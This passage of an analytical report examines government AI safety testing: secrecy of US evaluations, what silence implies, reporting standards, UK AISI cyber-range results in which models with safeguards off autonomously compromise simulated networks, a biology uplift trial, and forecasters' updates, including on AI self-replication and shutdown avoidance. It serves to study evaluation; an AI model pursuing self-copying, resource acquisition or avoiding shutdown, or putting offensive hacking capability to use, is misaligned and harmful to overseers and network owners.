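The best reason for secrecy is that some results are dangerous to publish. A detailed biology report could show an attacker which steps a model can help with. *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (Hickok, 2026) opposes the secrecy but concedes that a public hacking benchmark could show hostile governments which exploits American testers can and can't detect.

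This justifies withholding the tasks and the model's answers, but it is a much weaker reason for withholding the number of tasks, the budget or the score the testers would have treated as dangerous. Hickok objects that the June order requires no unclassified summary for Congress, gives Congress's auditors no role, and leaves no way to get the criteria or results through freedom-of-information requests.

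A better argument for publishing nothing is that selective publication would help attackers. If testers published a summary only when the result was reassuring, attackers would soon learn that a missing summary marks a model worth trying. A tester can avoid sending that signal by staying silent about every model, even though most of what it then withholds is harmless. It can also publish the same kind of short summary for every model, but then it has to announce the bad results too.

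Commercial confidentiality is a good reason to withhold a test report before a model's release, when the report could reveal a company's plans. After release, rivals can test the model themselves, so little remains to protect except the company's own methods for getting the most out of it. There is no sign in the Journal's account of the June halt that the companies wanted it. OpenAI had called that month for the centre to get more resources and responsibilities.

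The testers also depend on companies giving them access voluntarily, and a tester that embarrasses a company might not get its next model. UK AISI's experience is mildly reassuring, because it has published unflattering findings about both Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, and the interruption in September came from the White House, not from an offended company. But outsiders can't see whether a tester softened a report to keep a company friendly. The DeepSeek reports fit this explanation as well, since the centre had no access to lose.

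Concerns about hazards, trade secrets and access would normally lead to different decisions for different models. The June halt covered every assessment at once.

### What silence tells a reader

In separate 1981 papers, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom worked out when it is correct to treat a missing report as bad news.

Suppose ten sellers hold certificates of their products' quality, each with a different score from 1 to 10. If nobody shows a certificate, buyers assume the average, 5.5, so the sellers with scores of 6 and above gain by showing theirs. Buyers then know that the silent sellers have scores from 1 to 5 and assume an average of 3, so the sellers with 4 and 5 show theirs too. For the same reason, the seller with a 3 shows next, and then the seller with a 2. Only the seller with a 1 stays silent, and buyers can infer that score.

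The argument works only if buyers know that sellers have certificates, showing one is free, forging one is impossible, and sellers want buyers to think well of the product. Government testing fails several of these conditions. The tester isn't selling the model, and a ban or a secrecy rule may prevent it from publishing. The developer wants to look good, but it may not have permission to release the government's findings. A counterexample is OpenAI's 2024 system card for o1, which left out government results that turned out to be unremarkable.

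The size of the inference depends on how likely the tester was to stay silent anyway. Let q be the probability that something unrelated to the result, such as a ban or a shortage of staff, stops the tester from publishing. Take the suspicious view that a tester who is free to publish releases every negative result and hides every positive one. Silence is then certain after a positive result and has probability q after a negative one:

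likelihood ratio of silence = P(silence | positive) / P(silence | negative) = 1 / q

Suppose the worried observer starts with a 50% estimate that the unseen test was positive, and the optimist with 5%:

| q | Likelihood ratio | Worried observer, from 50% | Optimist, from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 100% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 90.9% | 34.5% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 66.7% | 9.5% |
| 0.9 | 1.11 | 52.6% | 5.5% |
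| 1 | 1 | 50% | 5% |

The top row is the case Grossman and Milgrom described. The bottom row is roughly the American situation since June 2026, when a general halt would have suppressed good and bad results alike. Under such a halt, silence about a particular model should not change anyone's estimate of its risk.

The period before June is harder to interpret, because the centre was publishing reports on DeepSeek but apparently none devoted to new American models. Even then, though, it usually didn't publish its evaluations. If about nine in ten went unpublished and one in ten found something dangerous, q is about 0.89 even on the suspicious view, and the worried observer would be justified in moving only from 50% to about 53%.

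The optimist may reject the suspicious view and believe instead that officials would warn people if they found a serious danger, but would not bother to write up a negative result. Silence then has probability q after a positive result and is certain after a negative one, so the likelihood ratio is q instead of 1/q. If q is 0.5, silence lowers the optimist's estimate from 5% to 2.6% while it raises the worried observer's from 50% to 66.7%.

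A published negative result can hardly make a reasonable reader more afraid, but the absence of a published result can. That absence is equivocal evidence in Benoît and Dubra's sense, because its meaning depends on what the reader assumes about the tester's motives. An optimist can point out that UK AISI published its bad news about Astra and that the American centre published DeepSeek's flaws. A worried observer can answer that the American centre has never had to choose in public between warning people and embarrassing a leading American company.

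Outsiders can also watch what governments do. In 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, a clear sign that officials were alarmed. But the controls were a poor guide to the test results, since the centre's evaluations seemed to have had little influence on the decision, according to Transformer.

The American halt arguably weakens the optimist's case more than the worried observer's, because the optimist relies on a long run of clean results across successive models. Any clean results the centre has obtained since June can't persuade people who haven't seen them.

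### The least a summary should contain

A tester doesn't have to publish everything for outsiders to learn something. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for reporting benchmark tests related to chemical and biological weapons. They wrote it for AI developers' reports after consulting 23 experts, and think that much of it also applies to fields such as hacking. It has 28 criteria in six groups. A reader who only wants to judge a test's sensitivity needs fewer, and the joint reports of 2024 already met many of them:

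| What a summary should give | Why it affects sensitivity | Joint reports of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| The harm in question, and a score, fixed beforehand, that would rule the capability out | Without a threshold, "no dangerous capability" has no definite meaning | No threshold |
| The number and format of the tasks, with a sample | A few tasks, or tasks unlike the real work, can miss a capability | Given for published tests, though many British tasks stayed private |
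| The version of the model, and which safeguards were on | Refusals or an unfinished version can hide ability | Given, including the problems with the early o1 |
| Prompts, tools, attempts, budget and any further training | Weak elicitation lowers the score | Mostly given |
| Scores with their uncertainty, and scores under other set-ups | A score that rises with more effort is only a lower limit | Error bars, and a few other set-ups |
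| A comparison with people | It shows how hard the tasks are | Given for biology and Cybench |

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the first item with an invented multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. The testers state in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, while a higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill. The test is deliberately easier than real laboratory work, so a dangerous model should pass it. The test therefore has high sensitivity but produces many false alarms, which is acceptable when a reader wants to learn from a negative result.

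A summary that omits the number of attempts can be almost useless, because readers can't tell how much to change their estimates. Suppose testers report only that a model failed a task, and that a 5% success rate would be dangerous. A single attempt would detect a model with that success rate only 5% of the time, so a reader who thought the model was 50% likely to be dangerous should lower that estimate to 48.7%. Ten failed attempts would lower it to 37%, and a hundred to 0.6%.

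Developers' own reports often omit such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed of spring 2025. Of the 23 criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. No report gave a sample question, a full account of elicitation, or the evidence that would have changed its conclusion. A reader needs all three to estimate sensitivity.

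Two of their examples show how much the details matter:

- OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a test of virology troubleshooting in which the model picks one correct answer. When the test's designers used their harder version, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version had hidden the gain.
- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts, Gemini beat them on three of the six tests and was plausibly level on the others.

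Reed and colleagues looked at only three reports, had to make some subjective judgements, and thought reporting was becoming more detailed over time. The standard also measures the quality of the reporting, not the test, so a badly designed test can comply with it. But a complete summary lets a reader work out that such a test had low sensitivity, which is far more useful than a bare statement that the testers found nothing.

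McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a developer redact details too dangerous to publish, show them to an independent body such as a government AI institute, and publish that body's statement. When a government institute does the testing, another body has to vouch for it. UK AISI and the American centre could do this for each other if their governments let them see the same models. A legislative committee with security clearance could also do it, though it would need technical staff.

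The public part could then be very short. A tester might state that it gave a version of the model without safeguards 60 hacking tasks, with ten attempts at each and 50 million tokens per attempt. It might add that the model solved 12% of the tasks, and that the tester had decided beforehand to treat more than 20% as dangerous. None of that would help an attacker, but an outsider could use it to start estimating what the test might have missed.

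## How long a negative result stays true

Even a complete test summary covers only one version of a model during the days testers had access to it. The result may stay true of that version, but developers update their models, users build better tools around them, and rivals release stronger ones. Anyone who cites a negative result as a reason to worry less about AI in general therefore needs to know how soon a stronger model will make it out of date.

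Hacking offers the best evidence on this, because UK AISI has tested for it since 2023 and publishes much of what it finds.

### From single tasks to whole networks

UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) described trends in AI using two years of the institute's evaluations. In the 2024 tests, the models had solved fewer than half of the apprentice-level hacking tasks. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025, so the first success may have come only four months after the o1 report. A year later, Anthropic's Mythos Preview solved expert-level tasks 73% of the time.

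By then UK AISI had also begun to use cyber ranges, simulated networks in which an attacker has to chain many steps together. The first, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, which the institute thinks would take a person about 20 hours. McFadyen and colleagues describe the goal as stealing sensitive data from a protected internal database, and testers record progress at nine milestones. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached that limit.

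Mythos Preview failed a second range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. UK AISI warned against reading much into this, because the model got stuck on the range's ordinary computers, so the test did not show what it could do to the industrial ones. In May the institute reported that a later checkpoint, or saved version, of the same model solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10. The negative result had lasted about a month. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, UK AISI warns that later versions of one model can change estimates of what the best AI can do.

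OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also finished The Last Ones. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that it did so in 2 of 10 attempts, while UK AISI counted 3 of 10 in May.

Both ranges were easier to attack than a real company's network. They had no defenders or defensive software, and models started with network access and were not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once given network access, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

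### Zero Energy

UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. It simulates the network of a firm that does sensitive commercial research, with no deliberately planted way in. The attacker has to recover the administrator's password hash, a scrambled form of the password, for the research part of the network. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on cyber defence, reviewed the design and found no complete route to that goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. UK AISI told the models the goal but gave them no hints.

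It published the results on 1 December 2026:

| Model | Released | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | None | n/a | n/a |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault had cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools, behaviour UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. The institute considers this support for OpenAI's rating of both models as "Critical" in cyber security. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model can earn that rating by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

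A model that always solved Zero Energy was released only about two months after one that always failed. The speed surprised UK AISI, which had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. UK AISI had been raising its forecasts all year, according to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy*.

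UK AISI attached many caveats. It had switched off the models' safeguards. The network's machines had automatic protection, but there was no security team to notice and respond to an intruder. One of Windows' defences against password theft was off because it worked badly in the simulation, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.

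The most awkward caveat is that a misconfigured router let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that UK AISI called this a position of "assumed compromise", though the models still had no login credentials. The results therefore provide little evidence about whether a model could get into such a network from outside. The comparison between models is more reliable, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same head start and still failed.

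Other limits of the test may have made the model seem less capable than it is. UK AISI thinks better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the model could all have improved the results, so it treats them as a minimum.

### An expiry date

UK AISI's estimates of how quickly models improve at hacking give a rough idea of how long a negative test result stays true. The estimates track the time horizon at 80% reliability, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In November 2025 UK AISI estimated that the best models' horizon was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised this to 4.7 months, measured since late 2024.

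Suppose the best models have a horizon of L today and the horizon doubles every d months. After t months it will be L × 2^(t/d). If models become dangerous at k times today's horizon, the negative result expires when 2^(t/d) = k, which gives:

t = d × log2(k)

| Danger begins at | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times the measured level | 8 months | 5 months |
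| 8 times | 24 months | 14 months |
| 32 times | 40 months | 24 months |
| 128 times | 56 months | 33 months |

Between November and February, the estimated time that a negative result with an eightfold margin stays true fell from 24 months to 14, although no test result had changed.

The logarithm also makes some disagreements about the danger level matter less for timing. Suppose the worried observer thinks danger begins at twice the measured level and the optimist thinks it begins at 32 times. Their thresholds differ by a factor of 16, but at the faster rate their predicted dates differ by only 19 months, because each doubling of the margin adds just one doubling time.

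When a test is weak, the true margin can be much smaller than the measured one. If determined users can reach g times the measured horizon, the formula becomes t = d × log2(k/g). For the strongest models of 2026, a larger token budget alone raised the horizon about sevenfold. With k = 8 and g = 7, a negative result from the small-budget test stays true for less than one month at the faster rate. The gap was probably smaller for the models of 2024, which gained less from extra tokens.

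### What could break the estimate

The most doubtful assumption is that growth is steady. UK AISI says its fitted curve is "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were both well above the 4.7-month trend. The institute couldn't tell whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

A rough check on past models also suggests that the formula can greatly overestimate how long a negative result stays true. The Last Ones takes a person about 20 hours, 75 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon of 16 minutes. At 4.7 months per doubling, models should have needed about 29 months to reach a 20-hour horizon. Mythos Preview finished the range about six months after Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5. The comparison is biased against the formula because Mythos Preview succeeded only three times in ten and had 40 times the token budget, though an attacker can also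 spend more and try again.

The current doubling time is less uncertain than whether the trend will continue. UK AISI found a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months when it left any single model out of its data. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the research firm Lyptus Research, working with ten security professionals, got 5.7 months since 2024. METR's data on software tasks imply 4.2 months. With an eightfold margin, these figures imply that a negative result expires after 12 to 17 months. The estimates share some weaknesses, though. UK AISI timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and estimated the rest, and only six tasks take a person eight hours or more. UK AISI also found that raising the limit on computing power changes how fast the best models seem to improve.

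Task length may be the wrong measure of danger. Some tasks that people do quickly are hard for AI models, and some that take people a long time are easy for them. A model that can complete very long tasks could still fail at an attack that depends on staying hidden from a security team.

The formula also assumes that the danger line stays put. If defenders improve so that the horizon needed to do harm doubles every m months, the time to expiry becomes:

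t = log2(k) / (1/d − 1/m)

With k = 8, d = 4.7 and m = 12, a clean result stays true for 23 months instead of 14. If defenders improve as fast as attackers' models do, it stays true indefinitely. Nobody has measured m, so optimists who rely on it and worried observers who leave it out are both guessing.

Finally, the formula estimates when some model becomes dangerous, but attackers may not be able to use such a model freely until later. Developers guard and monitor their best models, but anyone can download an open-weight model (one whose weights are published) and remove its safeguards. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025. Adding 4 to 7 months to the 14-month estimate gives 18 to 21 months before attackers have an unguarded model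 of that ability. The institute cautions that the lag doesn't predict whether open models will match the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made.

UK AISI and the American centre also jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, and found it worse at hacking than the leading closed American models. UK AISI posted that assessment in July 2026, so o1 appears to be the last American model the two bodies reported on jointly, though not the last model overall.

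### Biology

No similar estimate exists for biology, because the best public evidence comes from a single trial. In 2024, US AISI suggested studying whether people do better at real laboratory tasks with a model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran such a study in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience.

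The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. The researchers randomly chose 77 participants to have access to the internet and to leading AI models with their safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Everyone worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in.

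Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial is therefore compatible with AI help cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half.

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If we use those chances as the trial's sensitivity and its specificity is 0.95, an observer who was 50% sure that AI doubles a novice's odds should lower that to about 40%. An observer who was 50% sure that AI triples them should lower that to about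 22%.

Other measures slightly favoured the group with AI. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further in 21 of the 22 steps tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated a 1.4-fold gain on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

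The participants' trouble with the AI models explains part of the small effect. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Two in five people never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. People who used AI more did no better at growing cells. Better models could fix the errors, and practice might help people use the models well, so the result may become outdated even if scores on biology benchmarks don't improve.

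The trial's result was already becoming outdated when Hong and colleagues published it on 18 February 2026, because the newest model in the trial was six months old. Most of the work relied on older models such as OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5. Participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks and to Claude Opus 4.1 only for the last few days. Hong and colleagues say the results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst-case risk.

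The trial measured novices only once, so it can't give a doubling time, and using the one for hacking would be a mistake. A hacking agent does the whole job on a computer, while a novice in a laboratory has to turn a model's advice into careful work by hand. If manual skill is the main limit, a model could become far more knowledgeable without changing the result much.

### Do better scores become real harm?

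An optimist can accept all the benchmark evidence and still doubt that it means more harm. The trial supports this doubt for biology, since models that beat experts on written tests gave novices little measurable help.

Evidence from hacking gives some support too. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* judged that the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. In May 2026 the industrial security company Dragos described an intruder who used commercial AI, mostly Claude, against several Mexican government bodies. The AI identified a water utility's management system as a route to the industrial controls, but it wrote no new kind of exploit, and Dragos found no evidence that the attacker reached the controls. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* (2026) reports this case and adds that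 attackers disrupted water utilities in at least seven American states over six months, but that nobody has publicly attributed those attacks to AI.

However, attribution is a weak test of the optimist's claim, because victims often can't tell what tools an attacker used. When a cyber-attack led Britain's work and pensions ministry to take services offline in November 2026, Engadget called the attack AI-powered, but Cyprus Mail's *Burnham to highlight ‘huge risks’ of frontier AI* (2026) reported that the ministry was still working with the NCSC to find the cause.

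Tests on real equipment give clearer evidence, which weighs against the optimistic view. The consultancy Booz Allen tested AI models on a laboratory copy of a factory network with real controllers and a robotic arm. The models met all eight attack objectives, and one reached the industrial controls about 16 minutes after breaking in. They mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, as a skilled engineer might. Firewalls and other defences slowed them, but they often found another route. Like the Mexican case, this suggests that AI's main contribution so far is to reduce the time and expertise attackers need, which could increase the number of attacks without making them more sophisticated.

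UK AISI ran a similar test on a working research platform that its own engineers had built. Using less than £150 in tokens, one model found a five-step attack that would have let an ordinary user reach other users' data. The engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

The optimist is arguing for a larger k. If the gap between a simulated network and a defended one is a factor of four, it delays the danger by two doublings, or about nine months at the faster rate, but doesn't remove it. The argument is much stronger if attackers are held back by something that longer horizons don't supply. The NCSC says that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine, and UK AISI has said since April that it intends to build ranges with real-time monitoring and response. If models keep failing on those ranges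 while their horizons grow, that will be good evidence that task length was the wrong thing to worry about.

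## Whether forecasters and experts changed their estimates

The best evidence would come from asking the same people for a risk estimate before a government test and again after they had read its results. Nobody seems to have published such a survey for the 2024 joint reports or for any later government test. The available evidence is indirect and consists of forecasts about other tests, public reactions to the joint reports, and psychology experiments on unrelated subjects.

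Most of the forecasts come from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict. It has worked with real people who hold the views of the optimist and the worried observer.

### Two groups that barely moved

In 2022 the institute ran a tournament in which specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a record of accurate predictions, explained to each other their estimates of threats to humanity. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group materially changed the other's estimates in four months, even though participants had incentives to share their best arguments. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not had enough time to absorb the case for worrying about AI.

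The institute tried again in the spring of 2023 with fewer people and more discussion. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes this second project. It brought together 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists, and 11 "concerned" participants, all specialists. The concerned participants were recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common. For eight weeks the two groups read, made forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

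All participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among sceptics and fell from 25% to 20% among concerned participants. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them credited the attention AI risk had begun to get from policymakers and the public after GPT-4's release, not the sceptics' arguments.

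Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main reason they disagreed. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group reasoned that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of disasters, the medians were much closer, at 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Much of the disagreement was therefore about timing, and a test of one model provides little evidence about that.

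In other fields, people who work with their opponents also rarely change sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* covers scholars who had run joint studies with their critics. About 34% said that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave answers too complicated to count as either.

### What a clean record would be worth

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked which events by 2030 would change participants' minds. The question expected to narrow the gap most was whether METR, then called ARC Evals, or a similar group would conclude from a dangerous-capability evaluation by the end of 2030 that leading models could devise effective ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down.

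The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant gave it 25%. If testers did find these abilities, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to 1%, while the median concerned participant's would stay at 25%. If they did not, the median sceptic's estimate would stay at 0.1% and the median concerned participant's would drop to 22.78%.

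Participants gave only the first of each pair of answers. The researchers calculated the second from the rule that today's estimate must equal the average of the possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities. The group medians don't have to follow this rule, because each can come from a different person. One concerned participant, whom the study calls Yael, started at 22.9% and gave the finding a 31.5% chance. Yael's estimate would rise to 30.5% with the finding and fall to 19.4% without it. A sceptic called Blake would go from 0.2% to 0.22% with the finding and 0.196% without it. If the testers found nothing, the gap between the two would shrink from 22.7 points to 19.2, almost entirely because Yael's estimate would fall.

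Yael's estimate fell by a meaningful 3.5 points, but that was in response to seven years without the finding. A single government test that lasts a few weeks and finds no dangerous capability should lower it much less.

Participants also disagreed about whether the finding would be bad news. One concerned participant said that evaluations good enough to reveal such behaviour by 2030 would be slightly reassuring. Another thought the finding would make a good policy response more likely but also mean that dangerous AI was arriving sooner, and couldn't say which effect was larger. Such disagreements help explain why the concerned group's median didn't move. Nearly all the sceptics thought the finding would be bad news, though one objected that a model might only barely have the abilities and that people would respond by adding protections.

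The exact numbers deserve little weight. Participants answered almost the same question twice, and the concerned group's median estimate without a finding was 12% when they spent about ten minutes on it, about half the figure when they spent about an hour. There were also only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed strongly, so the direction of their answers is more trustworthy than the size.

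Participants also considered whether the US would, by 2030, require AI systems to be tested before deployment. Learning the answer would not have changed the median participant's estimate of AI risk in either group. A testing law might reduce the danger, but its passage might also mean that AI had become alarming enough to need one.

The concerned participants also gave a lot of weight to the views of people they trusted. If at least three of five named safety researchers said that their own estimates had halved, the concerned median would drop to 6%, a far larger fall than after years of clean tests. The sceptics' median wouldn't change in that case, but it would rise to 1% if superforecasters became much more worried. A government report may therefore change few minds directly but still shift estimates if it persuades the people each side trusts.

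### A positive result that came early

In its 2025 study *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the Forecasting Research Institute examined how a positive test result would affect estimates of risk. Forty-six experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people.

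The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI model matched the best of several expert teams on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers troubleshooting virology experiments. Most participants did not expect a model to do this until after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 did so in April 2025, within months of the survey.

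The experts had in effect said that their estimate would rise fivefold if a certain event happened, and it later did. The institute did not report a second round of estimates from them, so nobody can check whether they raised their estimate as they had said.

The experts also thought safeguards would reduce the risk substantially. The median expert put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% with protections against jailbreaks and a legal duty for companies that sell made-to-order DNA to check their customers and orders. The Claude 3.5 Sonnet report found modest capability scores and weak safeguards. By these experts' reasoning, weak safeguards matter a lot once the capability exists.

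### A trial that came back negative

*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, comes closest to measuring estimates before and after a negative result. It surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before they knew the outcome of a laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which novices with AI did no better than novices with only the internet. The trial tested for a dangerous capability, but a nonprofit, Active Site, ran it, not a government.

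The result surprised most of the forecasters. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI and 12% of those without it would finish the three core tasks. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Superforecasters came closest, forecasting 16% with AI and 8% without. The virologists, who knew the work best, were furthest off, forecasting 40% and 30%.

Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters learned the results and saw one another's forecasts. They then re-estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six forecasters lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it.

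The typical forecaster did not change their estimate, even after a surprising negative result. Of the 35 who did, 26 lowered it and nine raised it. If each had been equally likely to go up or down, at least 26 would have gone down only about three times in a thousand. The nine who raised their estimates may have had good reasons. Someone who had expected even fewer successes with AI could take the result as mildly bad news, and forecasters could also have been responding to other news from the three months between the two surveys.

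For an observer who was 50% sure that AI triples a novice's odds of success, the trial justified a fall of 56% of the starting figure. For one who was 50% sure that AI doubles them, it justified a fall of 20%. The forecasters' fall of a third lies between the two. It even looks large, because their question also covered laboratory accidents and attacks by skilled people, which have little to do with help for novices.

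The forecasters also did not expect the result to last. Most lowered their predictions for repeat trials, but the median forecast was still for the success rate with AI to rise from 7% in a 2026 trial to 11% in 2030. Their estimates of outbreak risk moved much closer together, though Parry and colleagues acknowledge that some of this may have come from the forecasters seeing one another's numbers.

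The starting figure of 0.3% suggests that people overstate how much a future test result would change their estimates. Active Site first approached the institute in August 2025, four months after o3 had matched the virologists. If forecasters had responded to o3's score as the experts in the earlier study predicted, the median should have been nearer 1.5%. Perhaps a score seems less frightening once a model has reached it and no disaster has followed. This is only a hint, because the two studies surveyed different groups and worded the outbreak question slightly differently.

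### Rising expectations

The institute's expert panel has moved slightly in the other direction on a broader question, how important AI is likely to be by 2040. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers from the summer of 2025 with those from April and May 2026. Panellists used a ten-level scale on which credit cards are a 7 and the rise of humans is a 10. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

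This is a measure of importance, and many of the panellists who expect AI to matter more also expect it to do good. Some 58% of the experts and 70% of the superforecasters predicted a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years. The rise is therefore weak evidence about their estimates of danger. It does show that these forecasters expected AI to be more powerful after nine months of AI news, which included the negative laboratory trial.

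Expert forecasts may still lag behind AI progress. On 8 May METR published a result for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which could complete software tasks of about three hours with 80% reliability. The median expert had predicted 3.4 hours for the best model at the end of the year. The survey closed three days after METR's announcement, so few panellists could have taken it into account.

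### Positive results move people more

Most of the figures below show how people said they would change their estimates, and only the last row shows a change that followed a real result. The first four rows give the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the other three give the chance of a deadly human-caused outbreak in 2028.

| Result | Who answered | Median before | Median after |
|---|---|---|---|
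| Testers find that AI can copy itself and avoid shutdown | Sceptics | 0.1% | 1% |
| Same finding | Concerned | 25% | 25% |
| No such finding by the end of 2030 | Sceptics | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| No such finding by the end of 2030 | Concerned | 25% | 22.8% |
| AI matches top virologists on a test | Biology and biosecurity experts | 0.3% | 1.5% |
| A new trial finds that AI makes novices five times as likely to succeed | Forecasters and experts | 0.3% | 0.7% |
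| The 2025 trial finds no significant gain | Forecasters and experts | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Apart from the concerned group, people expected positive results to multiply their estimates by two to ten and negative results to divide them by 1.5 at most. A separate model, in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, gives a similar increase. It raises the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone terrorist from 0.1% to 0.6% if AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and if a study of attack planning also found a significant effect.

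Much of this is arithmetic rather than caution or bias. Suppose a sceptic gives the shutdown finding a 1% chance and would raise their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1% if it came. If it doesn't come, they have to lower their estimate by only 0.009 percentage points, which disappears in rounding. The concerned group thought the finding was more likely, so its absence lowered their estimates more.

The arithmetic explains the response to the trial less well, because most forecasters had wrongly expected AI to help. Nearly half of them still didn't change their estimates, which fits better with a belief that the result would soon be out of date or that most of the risk never depended on novices.

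### Two responses to the Sonnet report

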